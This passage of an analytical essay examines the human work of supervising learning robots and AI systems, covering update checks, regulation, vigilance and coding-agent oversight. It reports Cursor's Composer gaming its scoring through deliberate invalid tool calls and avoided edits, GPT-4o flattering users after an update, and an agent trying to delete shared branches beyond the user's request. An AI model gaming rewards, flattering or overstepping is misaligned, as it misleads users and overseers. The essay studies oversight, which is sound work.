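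Suppose a company expands from one warehouse to 100, each with the same number of robots, and b is 0.5. If everything the robots learn in one warehouse is useful in all the others, the company needs ten times as many people to handle interventions. If none of it is, the company needs 100 times as many, because the robots in each warehouse have to learn from scratch. If an hour of experience in another warehouse is worth a tenth of an hour in the same warehouse, each warehouse has 10.9 times as much useful experience as the original one had, and the company needs about 30 times as many people. The number of people needed can therefore depend as much on how well lessons transfer between warehouses as on how fast the robots learn.

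The experiments so far provide little evidence on this. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its policies on robots that had not taken part in training, which does test transfer between machines. But these robots were the same model and did the same five tasks, and the T-shirts came in the same three colours as in training. The researchers leave more varied tasks, other robots and longer deployments to future work.

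Companies also choose harder work as their machines improve. If a packing robot's intervention rate halves, its owner can employ half as many supervisors, or keep them all and start accepting fragile goods until the rate returns to its earlier level. Waymo's steady rate of remote assistance stops per mile in California could mean that its cars had stopped improving in this respect, or that improvement and harder driving cancelled each other out. A constant intervention rate is therefore weak evidence against learning, although the company still has to pay for the supervision.

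Some of these increases are temporary. A company that opens in a new city could send extra supervisors there for the first few months and move them on when the rate falls. The number of supervisors it needs would then depend more on how many cities it opens in at once than on the size of its fleet. A shortage of supervisors would slow its expansion but might hardly affect service in cities where it already operates.

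### Mistakes that are too costly to learn from

A fleet that learns from interventions must fail, or nearly fail, in order to learn. That is acceptable if a robot drops a shirt, but some mistakes must not happen even once. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues studied this problem in *Trial without Error*. A person watched an AI agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, as defined by the researchers. In Pong, for example, the person kept the agent's paddle out of an area at the bottom of the screen. After about four hours, a second model, trained on the person's decisions, took over the blocking.

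Using a second model to block the agent prevented every catastrophe when the catastrophes were easy to recognise. When they were more complex, it prevented only some, and the agent found situations in which the second model failed to block it.

Saunders and colleagues then estimated how much human labour the method would need in harder environments. They multiplied three numbers: the time a person needs to judge one action, the number of actions the person sees for each catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples the second model needs. Suppose these are one second, 10,000 and 1,000. The person would then have to watch for about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. If only one action in a million were catastrophic, it would take about 140 years of full-time work. The researchers concluded that the method would need an infeasible amount of labour in harder environments.

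Their agents learned from scratch, and a modern model that already knows a lot about the world might need far fewer than 1,000 examples. If 1,000 people each watched one robot in a large fleet, they would collect the examples 1,000 times faster than one person would, but the total hours of work would be the same. As dangerous mistakes become rarer, collecting each example takes more hours of uneventful watching.

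## Checking what a system has learned

An operator who takes over a packing robot to correct it is supervising that robot's action. Once the correction is used in training, someone also has to check the change to the policy, which can affect every robot in the fleet. Watching one robot for an afternoon is a poor check, because the new policy may handle that day's orders well and fail on an item that arrives a week later.

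A test result applies only to the version tested. If version 12 of an order-packing system packed 980 of 1,000 test orders correctly, version 13 will probably do about as well, but only if the update changed little. After each update, someone must therefore decide how much of the earlier checking to repeat.

### The cost of checking every version

Suppose a full check takes 40 hours of expert time, spent on running difficult cases, studying the failures and deciding whether the version is good enough. A cheaper schedule would keep one full check per quarter and give every other version a partial check of four hours. The hours per year are:

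| Releases | Versions | All checks full | Mostly partial checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 | 160 | 160 |
| Weekly | 52 | 2,080 | 352 |
| Daily | 365 | 14,600 | 1,604 |

Fully checking weekly releases would occupy one expert all year, and fully checking daily releases would occupy seven experts. One expert could handle either schedule if most of the checks were partial.

Employing seven experts is a greater burden for a small fleet than for a large one. Their 14,600 hours a year come to about five hours per car in a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, but more than 900 hours per robot in a fleet of 16. A company with a small fleet may therefore have to update less often or check less thoroughly.

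Adding experts doesn't always speed up a check, either. If the check includes running the robots for a week to see what breaks, a company with daily releases has to delay them or ship several more versions before it gets the result.

### What a partial check can miss

A fault that a partial check misses stays in service at least until the next full check. With weekly releases and quarterly full checks, the wait for that check is between one and twelve weeks, or six and a half on average.

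Experts with only four hours would test whatever the update was meant to change. If a company had retrained its robots on crumpled bags, they would test bags. Engineers can often trace which parts of a conventional program a change affects, but a neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so training on bags may also alter how the robot grips jars.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that EU product guidance lets manufacturers skip tests of anything a modification has not affected. CERRE is a think tank, and companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input for the series. With a neural network, manufacturers may need to run a test to find out what the modification has affected.

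An update to one system can also cause a fault in another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients and passes its own check. But the other two systems now receive scores that follow a different pattern from the ones their makers tested them on, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

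Small losses can also add up. Suppose a company accepts any version that is no more than 1% worse than the previous one, and each daily version is 0.5% worse. Every version passes, but after 30 days the system is 14% worse. If the company instead compared each version with the original, it would reject the third one, assuming its tests could measure such small differences.

### Tests, trials and rollback

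Hospitals typically introduce a new version of an AI device in stages. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* lists a change log, tests before release, an acceptance test at the hospital, a small "canary" deployment, closer monitoring, and finally full deployment with agreed conditions for returning to the previous version. Companies can use similar steps for robots and software agents, and each step saves a different part of the human work.

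Regression tests rerun cases that earlier versions handled correctly. Once someone has written a case and decided what counts as a pass, a computer can repeat it for every version. This saves experts from rechecking known problems, but they still have to look for new ones. A test is usually easy to write after a fault has appeared, but writing one beforehand requires someone to imagine the fault.

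A trial on a small part of the fleet depends less on people imagining faults in advance and limits the damage from a bad version, but it is slow to reveal rare faults. If an update causes a fault once in 100,000 miles, a company needs about 300,000 miles of driving for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Waymo's whole fleet drove that far in about 13 hours in February 2026, but a trial on 1% of its cars would have taken seven and a half weeks. A company that releases updates weekly would have to run trials on far more of its fleet or accept that it will catch only common faults in them.

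Rolling a system back to an earlier version spares experts an emergency repair and lets them look for the cause later, but someone must first notice the fault. In a system that keeps learning, records of the bad version's behaviour may already be in the training data. If so, engineers have to find and remove them, or the fault could return.

Finally, a company can limit what may change. If fixed software outside the learned policy caps a robot's speed and grip force, nobody has to recheck those caps after every update. However, the robot can't learn to work faster than the speed cap allows, even where that would be safe.

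### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these methods in April 2025 and still released an update that it withdrew within days. The update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback entered the training of a ChatGPT update. The model writes responses, and reward signals score them on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

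OpenAI believes that this change and others, including those to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to excessive focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

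The trial was a poor check on this update. OpenAI's small-scale trials measure, among other things, how often users press thumbs-up, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on such a test even if it had not become more useful. The testers' impressions were valuable because they did not depend on that feedback.

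The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

This is weak evidence for a shortage of supervisors, because the experts had noticed that something seemed "slightly off" and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the metrics. More hours might still have helped them turn that impression into a specific finding that could have stopped the launch. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even if the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy and to give experts' spot checks more weight. It also plans to let some volunteers try certain versions early. Much of this adds human work to each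 release.

### A new version every five hours

That kind of expert review is hard to combine with very frequent updates. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on how people respond to it, a method published in March 2026 according to Daily Dose of DS. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. If each version needed the 40-hour check, eight experts would have to be working at all times, which would take about 34 full-time employees.

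Cursor instead runs each new version through automated test suites and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. It also compares versions on real users. In one comparison, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. Cursor's software originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to avoid a bad score by making invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and they changed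 the scoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to get work done will notice. That seems more convincing for code than for conversation, because a programmer deletes an edit that doesn't work, while a ChatGPT user may enjoy bad advice. But this means Cursor's users do part of the checking, and Cursor's staffing costs don't include the time they spend repairing a bad version's edits. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, so a bad version could stay in use longer before anyone notices.

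### When every copy learns something different

One check of a shared model covers all its users, but it doesn't cover what each user's agent has stored in its own memory. Suppose there are 10,000 agents and a person needs five minutes to read one agent's notes. Reviewing them all once a month would take 833 hours, or about five full-time people. Five minutes is also far too short to test how an agent behaves. Testing each one for 40 hours would take 400,000 hours in total.

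The agents' owner could instead check a random sample, which would probably catch common problems but would almost always miss an error that only one agent has. If 1% of the agents have picked up the same bad habit, a review of 300 takes only 25 hours and has a 95% chance of including at least one agent with the habit. If a single agent has written down a dangerous instruction, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including that agent.

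Memory also makes a shared update harder to check. Testers may try a new model with an empty memory, while its users run it with months of accumulated notes. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. A rollback may not fully undo such effects, because notes written under the bad version can remain. Clearing the memory would remove those notes, along with everything useful the agent had learned.

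An owner could reduce the work by limiting what agents may store. For example, an agent could store facts about a project freely but need a person's approval to store a new instruction for itself. The reviewer would see only the entries most likely to change the agent's behaviour. The limit might be hard to enforce, since a "fact" such as "the tests always fail on Fridays" can also lead an agent to skip the tests.

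### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and some AI in products such as medical devices. The company that puts such a system on the market, called the provider, first has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes from learning after release are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed these changes during the first assessment.

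One of CERRE's examples is a hiring system that a company regularly retrains on the last twelve months of applications. Retraining may shift the system's accuracy for different groups of people. If the provider had planned for this and set limits on such shifts, new versions within those limits would probably need no new assessment, but a version outside them could need one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

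Another rule concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. According to the Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose a hiring system undervalues people who have taken a career break. The company then hires few of them, so the next round of training includes few examples of them doing well. A check that used only the company's hiring records would have the same gap.

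None of these requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For machinery, which includes many robots, the Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission's online text of Article 43 predates the Omnibus, but Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, published in November, still say that the Act allows approval of predetermined changes.

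The Omnibus may also discourage some updates. The Act will cover most high-risk systems released before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that releases a hiring system before December 2027 can therefore avoid the requirements by not changing its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

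### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves changes to medical AI in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain:

- the modifications it intends to make,
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them,
- an assessment of their impact.

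The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that this is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself or for its maker to replace the model however it likes.

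Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, received an update under such a plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the second version with the one the FDA authorised in 2024. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. The new version also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the old model if this information is missing.

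Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for the old one, and was also slightly better at ruling the disease out. These gains could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. It required the new version to meet the targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out that the FDA had accepted for the original, and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure. The new version easily met the second requirement.

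The comparison saved a great deal of expert work because IMVARIA could reuse the correct diagnoses. These had required discussions among specialists, long-term follow-up and, for 94.7% of the patients, surgical tissue samples. IMVARIA also had less to recheck for the 29 patients without a lung-capacity measurement, because the old model still handled them.

But a test set becomes less informative with repeated use. If a developer tries 50 versions on the same 300 patients and keeps the best, part of that version's advantage will be luck. These patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how well the software performs after more recent changes in scanners or patients. A device that learned continuously would need to be tested on new patients with new expert diagnoses, which would reduce the saving.

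### Whether advance approval saves attention

Suppose it takes 200 expert hours to write a plan and get it through review. Each update then takes 40 hours to check, whereas without the plan it would also need a new application and review, which take another 50 hours. The plan breaks even after four updates and saves 50 hours on each one after that. It would save a lot of time for a device that changes every month, but would mostly move the work earlier for one that changes every two years.

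Even then, the plan saves none of the 40 hours, because the manufacturer still has to check every version. It removes only the repeated applications and the regulator's work on them. To shorten the check, experts need other means, such as automated tests or reusable diagnoses.

Advance approval also requires experts to judge changes before seeing them. A broader plan takes longer to justify but leaves fewer updates that need a new assessment. CERRE notes that the breadth of a provider's first assessment also determines how the burden of later assessments falls on other companies. Freyer and colleagues argue that such plans suit only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, which leaves out much of what a continuously learning device might do. They add that how much flexibility the plans give in practice depends on what the regulator will accept.

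Few manufacturers had adopted the plans by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised that year (16.7%) had one. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since.

Many manufacturers avoid the problem by turning learning off. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, report that in the EU the paperwork and cost of reassessment often lead companies to sell devices whose models stay fixed. *AEGIS* likewise describes medical AI on the market as generally locked after approval. The FDA had still authorised more than 1,500 AI medical devices by June 2026. This supports a narrower version of the bottleneck argument, in which the cost of checking has helped to stop these devices from learning in use but has not kept them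 off the market.

A locked device still needs checking, because patients, scanners and medical practice change. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual deterioration, because such deterioration isn't a reportable event. If Fibresolve's detection rate fell by five percentage points, it would miss about four more of every 83 patients with the disease, and each miss could look like an ordinary difficult case.

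## When a supervisor is present but does not catch the error

Staffing figures such as Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent measure how many people are on duty, not how many errors they catch. A company's nominal supervision capacity is the number of hours it assigns to supervision. Its effective capacity is those hours multiplied by the probability that a supervisor catches an error in time. For example, someone who watches robots for eight hours and catches half of their errors in time provides four effective hours of supervision.

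The number of errors a supervisor catches in a shift is:

errors caught = errors per hour × hours on duty × probability of catching each error

Doubling fan-out doubles the errors per hour, but it also tends to lower the probability of catching each one. Suppose each robot makes one error an hour, and the supervisor has 30 seconds to notice it before it does damage. The supervisor checks the robots' screens in turn, one every 6 seconds. With five robots a full round takes 30 seconds, so the supervisor catches everything. For larger groups, the results of an eight-hour shift are:

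| Robots | Time per screen | Errors | Chance of catching each | Caught | Missed | Effective hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 seconds | 40 | 100% | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 seconds | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 seconds | 160 | 25% | 40 | 120 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 seconds | 160 | 19% | 30 | 130 | 1.5 |

A supervisor who moves from 10 robots to 20 catches no more errors, even when working just as fast. If the supervisor needs two extra seconds per screen to remember what each robot was doing, the number of errors caught falls from 40 to 30. A company that counted only interventions might not notice the problem, because the supervisor would look about as busy as before.

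### How reliable machines weaken their supervisors

Supervisors can also become less likely to catch an error as the machines improve, even if fan-out stays the same. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for this, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Automation leaves operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and both jobs become harder as the machine becomes more reliable.

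Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and then has to compensate. After months of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work requires more skill than normal.

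Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

Operators who haven't been following a process also need time to understand it. In plants under manual control, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. For driving, Koopman suggests 10 seconds may be enough for a driver who is ready to take over on an empty road, but 45 seconds or a minute may be needed if the situation is already dangerous. These times are expert judgements, not measurements. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 440 feet in 10 seconds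 and half a mile in a minute, so a remote person can rarely rescue a moving car, but can help more once it has stopped safely.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a person can hardly check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer makes them faster and better than people can. This matters less when results are easy to judge. The operators in *Learning from Fleet Experience* were worse at the robots' tasks than the final policies, but they could probably see whether a phone was in its box.

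### Rare errors are easier to miss

Laboratory experiments support the part of the argument about expectation. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target and varied how often it was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000 completed tasks, at one minute each, and misses errors at these rates:

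| Tasks with an error | Errors | Caught | Missed | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 465 | 35 | about 2 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | about 2.4 hours |

The supervisor misses a larger share of errors, but far fewer get through because the machine has improved so much. A reliable machine with weak supervision can therefore be safer than an unreliable one with good supervision. A company that assumes the supervisor still misses only 7% of errors would expect 0.7 missed errors per 1,000 tasks and get more than four times as many. A company would lose the safety benefit if it used the improved machine for more than about 12 times as much work, or for work in which each error does more harm.

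The effect may be much stronger for even rarer errors. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used a very large set of searches from an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

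Later studies have replicated the basic effect many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not reliably change. The shift was about as large among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, as among novices, so experience alone does not seem to protect supervisors.

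The true shift may be smaller than the published average. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. The shift was also larger when people were told after each answer whether it was right. Many supervisors get no such feedback, so laboratory results could overstate how much they miss.

Boredom may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete 1,420 searches each, and after a quarter of the searches asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If that is right, keeping supervisors engaged should help more than telling them to be suspicious. But even in the rare condition, targets appeared in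 10% of the images, and the participants were looking for letters on their own computers. Someone who supervises robots has a more varied job, but may also have to wait much longer for an error.

### When the supervisor introduces the error

Besides missing errors, a supervisor can turn a machine's correct action into a wrong one. Koopman describes a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with crossing traffic, though nobody was seriously hurt.

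The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a more recent case in Austin, Texas. The board's preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened at about 7:55 AM on 12 January 2026:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
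2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The Waymo asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus. The agent, who was in Michigan, then answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

There was no crash. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. The agent may have been influenced by the other vehicles, had a poor view or answered too quickly, but these are guesses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

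All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey had said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. It also asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection played a part. A missing licence seems an unlikely explanation because the agent was not one of Waymo's overseas staff. A slow connection also seems unlikely, since a typical delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter with a bus that was standing still.

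The agent's mistake also doesn't explain all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company had already recalled its software because cars that stopped for a bus could set off again too early. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. In November 2026 the road safety regulator NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The car in Austin might therefore have set off too early even without the agent's answer.

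Errors that supervisors introduce matter more as machines improve. Suppose a car sends 1,000 questions to remote agents and would get 50 of them wrong on its own. The agents correct 90% of those errors but give a wrong answer in 1% of the cases the car would have got right. They prevent 45 errors and introduce about 10. If the car improves until it would get only 5 of the 1,000 wrong, the same agents prevent 4 or 5 errors and still introduce about 10. With these numbers, asking the agents introduces more errors than it prevents once the car's own error rate falls below about 1.1%.

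A company could design the car to weigh the agent's answer against its own sensor data. In Austin, for example, the car could have sent the question to a second agent before passing a vehicle it had just stopped for. That would require more supervision, but only in the rare cases where the agent's answer conflicts with the sensor data.

### Missed errors as training data

In a system that learns, a missed error can also affect later behaviour. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* imitated attempts that people had judged successful. If a tired operator approves a box with a missing charger, that attempt becomes an example for the fleet to imitate. Over time, the failures remaining in the training data would be the ones that look like successes.

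*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar loop for software agents. As people tire or lose their understanding of the work, they approve more of what an agent proposes. If the developer trains the agent on those approvals as signs of success, it may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the work is right.

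The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that reviews other research and reports no experiment of its own. It presents the training loop only as a possibility. Some of its evidence for mental decline comes from activities quite different from supervision, such as writing essays with a language model, which was linked to reduced brain connectivity.

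Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can judge a search result after it appears, but has to follow an agent's plan through many steps while the agent acts. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it doesn't show that people will fail at it.

A company could look for this loop by having a second person recheck a random sample of the outcomes that entered training. The 96-robot fleet makes 24 attempts a minute, so a 2% sample would be about 29 attempts an hour. Rechecking them at half a minute each would take about a quarter of one person's time.

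### What helps supervisors catch errors

If machines can request help, supervisors don't have to watch a screen where nothing happens. In the ThriftyDAgger experiment described earlier, people completed more tasks when the robots called them than when they watched the robots full-time. Requests also make errors a larger share of the cases a person sees. But as the earlier calculation for ARMADA's detector showed, nearly all alarms are false once robots rarely fail, so supervisors would again be looking for rare errors.

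Planted test cases are another way to make errors seem more common. Many countries require airport security systems to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of bags and then notify the screener that the image was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

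When people had to look for both Ts and Os but the experimenters planted only one kind, they got better at finding only that kind. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted target, but did not search more thoroughly. This is a serious limit for systems that keep learning, because an update can cause a kind of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

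The planted cases also took a lot of time, since there were 50 of them for every 150 real ones. Other studies are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies helped in an earlier series by Wolfe's group. That remedy, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

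Having two people check the same work would cut misses from 30% to 9% if their mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because both people know that errors are rare and may find the same ones hard to see. Double checking also doubles the cost, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on it as mixed.

There seems to be less direct evidence for rotation and breaks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. The half-hour limit on attention is a good reason to expect them to help, but it does not show how much they would improve the supervision of AI systems. A company that let people watch for only 30 minutes in every hour would need twice as many watchers, unless they could do other useful work in between.

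A display can help a supervisor compare what a machine is doing with what it should be doing, but only if the supervisor looks at it. Bainbridge thought operators would stop watching such a display if the machine rarely failed. In search experiments that Becker and colleagues review, showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect either.

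Changing what people expect has had more success. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up in a simulated medical task, though the participants were not medical experts. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people more willing to report a target, and too willing in a mammography task. A person supervising robots who overreacted in this way would catch more failures but also interrupt more robots that were doing well.

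### Where future supervisors get their practice

Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose a trainee needs to handle 500 interventions to become competent. This takes 25 hours if the system needs 20 interventions an hour, about three months of full-time work if it needs one an hour, and about two and a half years if it needs one every ten hours.

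Large fleets may avoid this, because practice depends on how many interventions each person handles rather than how many each robot needs. If the intervention rate falls by 90% but each supervisor covers ten times as many robots, the trainee still reaches 500 interventions in the same time. The trainee may also see more unusual cases, since robots tend to learn the common ones first. The problem should be worse where one person oversees one system, as in many of the plants Bainbridge had in mind, or where a programmer supervises a single coding agent.

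Even in a large fleet, supervisors may lose their skill at the task they supervise. Waymo's agents advise cars without driving them, so their work gives them no driving practice. For now they can practise in their own cars, but few people pack orders or move laboratory samples outside work.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people regularly do their work without AI. Half an hour of practice leaves 7.5 hours of supervision in an eight-hour shift. If supervisors caught 70% of errors without practice, they would have to catch about 75% with it to provide the same number of effective hours. Neither paper shows whether practice would improve detection that much.

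Unlike the plants of 1983, fleets can record every failure and replay it to trainees anywhere. Replays can't cover faults that have never happened, so training also has to teach general ways to diagnose faults. As a result, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony. A company whose machines rarely fail would have to pay for that training when its supervisors seem least necessary.

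## Approving and reviewing the work of software agents

Robotaxi companies can train their remote staff and replay past failures for them. The supervisor of a software agent is usually its user, who has had no such training and has other work to do. A programmer might ask a coding agent for a new feature, answer some emails and come back to 400 changed lines to review.

Agents also act much faster than robots. An agent can open a dozen files and run several commands in the time a person needs to understand one of those steps. A person can easily see that a robot has dropped a jar, but a mistake in a program may show up only when someone uses the finished feature, perhaps weeks later.

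### Three ways to supervise an agent

A user can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work. Suppose an agent spends 40 minutes building a feature and requests permission 100 times. If each request takes the user 10 seconds and a review of the finished code takes 20 minutes, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | User's time | Can catch | Likely to miss |
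|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 17 minutes, in 100 pieces | A harmful command before it runs | A bad design built from harmless steps |
| Watch and interrupt | Up to 40 minutes | A wrong approach at an early stage | Actions too quick to stop |
| Review the result | 20 minutes, in one piece | Mistakes visible in the finished code | Damage already done along the way |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an error that approval could stop but a review at the end would find too late. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

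Under the fan-out rule, one person could supervise at most three such agents, whether by approving actions or reviewing results, and either would take the whole hour. But reviewing would take three 20-minute blocks, while approving would require a decision about every 11 seconds, usually on a different job from the last one.

Users cannot always supervise an agent while it works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of 5 of the 30 agents it examined, including two of the five browser agents in the index, cannot easily intervene until the agent has finished.

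A user could also require approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the user in the example would get about one request instead of 100. But the estimate relies on classifications made by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Some harmless-looking actions also prepare the way for harmful ones. Opening a file of passwords changes nothing, for instance, but the user may not get another good chance to stop the agent before it uses them.

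### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's study also shows how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, as they get used to it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.)

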